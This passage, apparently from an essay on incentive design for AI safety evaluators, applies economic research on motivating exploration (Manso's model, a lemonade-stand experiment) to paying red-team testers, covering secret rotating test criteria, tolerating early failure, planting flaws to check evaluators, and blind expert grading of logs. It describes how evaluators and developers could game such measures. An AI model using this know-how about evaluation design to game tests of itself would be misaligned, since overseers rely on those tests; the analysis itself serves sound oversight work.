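where k is the number of tasks revealed per round, t is the number of rounds and N is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks, revealing eight per round brings the limit to half its maximum after 50 rounds. Revealing one per round brings it to only 11%, but makes each round's score much noisier. In their simulations, the worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely changing the selection. They recommend using incident reports and audits to find gaps in the tests and fill them.

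A payer that hides its criteria from an evaluator could face a similar problem. After several contracts, the evaluator will know what the experts tend to examine, so the payer would have to keep changing what they examine.

Truong and colleagues also warn that private tests can make evaluation harder to audit. If the criteria for pay are secret, a developer could also pretend it had always meant to examine the area where an unwelcome report was weakest. Ederer and colleagues find that letting the employer choose the criteria after seeing the results can encourage even more balanced work, but the employer in their model only wants to save money, whereas a developer may also want a favourable report. A developer should therefore have an outsider make the random choice, or deposit the choice with one before testing begins.

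### Allowing early failure

Even with a perfect measure, a payer can discourage exploration by rewarding results too soon. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models a worker who in each of two periods can use a familiar method, try a new one or do nothing. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success suggests it is better than the familiar one.

Suppose a tester's usual attack works half the time. There is a 40% chance that a new attack works 90% of the time, and a 60% chance that it works only 10% of the time. The new attack therefore has a 42% chance of working on the first try, so a tester who needs a result immediately should use the old one. But if the new attack works once, it has a 79% chance of working again. A tester who tries the new attack first, then repeats it if it works and returns to the old one if it fails, can expect 1.04 successes in two attempts,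 compared with 1 from using the old attack twice.

In Manso's model, the best contract for encouraging the new method pays nothing for early success, because the familiar method is more likely to produce it. It pays for success in the second period, even after an early failure. A worker who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is risky enough, the contract may even reward the early failure.

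Threatening to dismiss workers who fail discourages them from doing nothing, but it also encourages them to stay with the familiar method.

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested these ideas in an experiment with 379 people, who each ran a simulated lemonade stand for up to 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager described a fairly profitable recipe for selling in the business district. The best strategy was to sell near a school, but that required a very different recipe, so people who moved there usually earned less at first. The next table shows the results for five contracts. A "franc" was worth one US cent.

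| Contract | Choices outside the business district, first 10 rounds | Ended near the school |
|---|---|---|
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds | 82% | 80% |
| 50 francs per round | 60% | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 51% | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds, but the game ends early if the first 10 earn under 800 francs | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with 250 francs for anyone whose game ends early | 59% | 65% |

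The last two figures for where people ended leave out the 34 people whose games finished early. Delayed profit-sharing clearly beat both flat pay and ordinary profit-sharing, but the difference between those two is less certain (p = 0.087).

People on flat pay explored more than those who shared the profits from the start, but less carefully than those with delayed profit-sharing. They averaged 24 seconds per decision, compared with 31 for the delayed group, and 55% kept good records of what they had tried, compared with 82%. The delayed group took more time over their decisions even in the first 10 rounds, when they earned nothing, presumably because what they learned would help them earn more later.

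This is useful evidence about AI evaluation because people explored less under ordinary profit-sharing, even though it rewarded exactly what the employer wanted. An evaluator that earns a bounty only for what it finds this week has a similar reason to repeat attacks it already knows.

Evaluators' short contracts make early failure hard to tolerate. Manso shows that a series of short contracts can't reproduce the best long-term one, and sometimes can't encourage exploration at all. An agreement covering several models over two or three years would let an evaluator spend the first few tests developing new methods. Manso also cites his research with Pierre Azoulay and Joshua Graff Zivin, which found that scientists whose funders tolerated early failure and waited longer to judge results did more creative work.

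However, the payer eventually has to recognise success. The lemonade sellers saw their profits after every round, but an evaluator that reports no danger in its tenth model may have excellent methods and nothing to find. The payer could test the evaluator on models with planted flaws at the end of the agreement. Otherwise, someone has to judge whether the new methods are any good.

### Asking an expert

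An expert can see things that a count misses. Given the logs and an hour with the testers, a good red-teamer could ask why they pursued one lead and dropped another, and whether their attacks were really different. The red-teamer could then grade the search regardless of what it found, so careful testers could still earn a good grade when the model is safe.

Even if a grade gives runs and probing the right weights, evaluators may be able to raise it by courting the expert, which is worth nothing to the payer. In the running example, if an hour of courting raises the grade as much as an hour of runs, the grade captures 91% of the possible gain. If it raises the grade as much as an hour of probing, the figure falls to 53%, still far above the 10% captured by counting runs. But courting, like padding, may be easier than real work, which would lower the grade's share of the gain.

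Holmström and Milgrom list attempts to influence decision-makers among the activities that bureaucracies try to restrict. Favouritism would be hard to avoid in AI evaluation, where there are few experts and many know each other. An expert might be generous to a former colleague or harsh towards a competitor. Experts may also prefer methods like their own, which would discourage the unusual ideas the payer hoped to encourage.

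A payer can reduce these problems by removing names from the logs and having the expert grade the logs before seeing the evaluator's conclusions. The expert shouldn't work for the developer, which might prefer a less thorough search. If the developer has agreed not to keep records of the tests, the evaluator would have to keep the logs and show them to the expert in confidence.

The payer should also find out how reliable the grades are before attaching much money to them. It could ask two experts to grade the same sessions independently. If their grades hardly agree, a bonus based on them would mostly reward luck. Even if the grades agree, the payer still has to check that the experts aren't both just favoring methods they already know.
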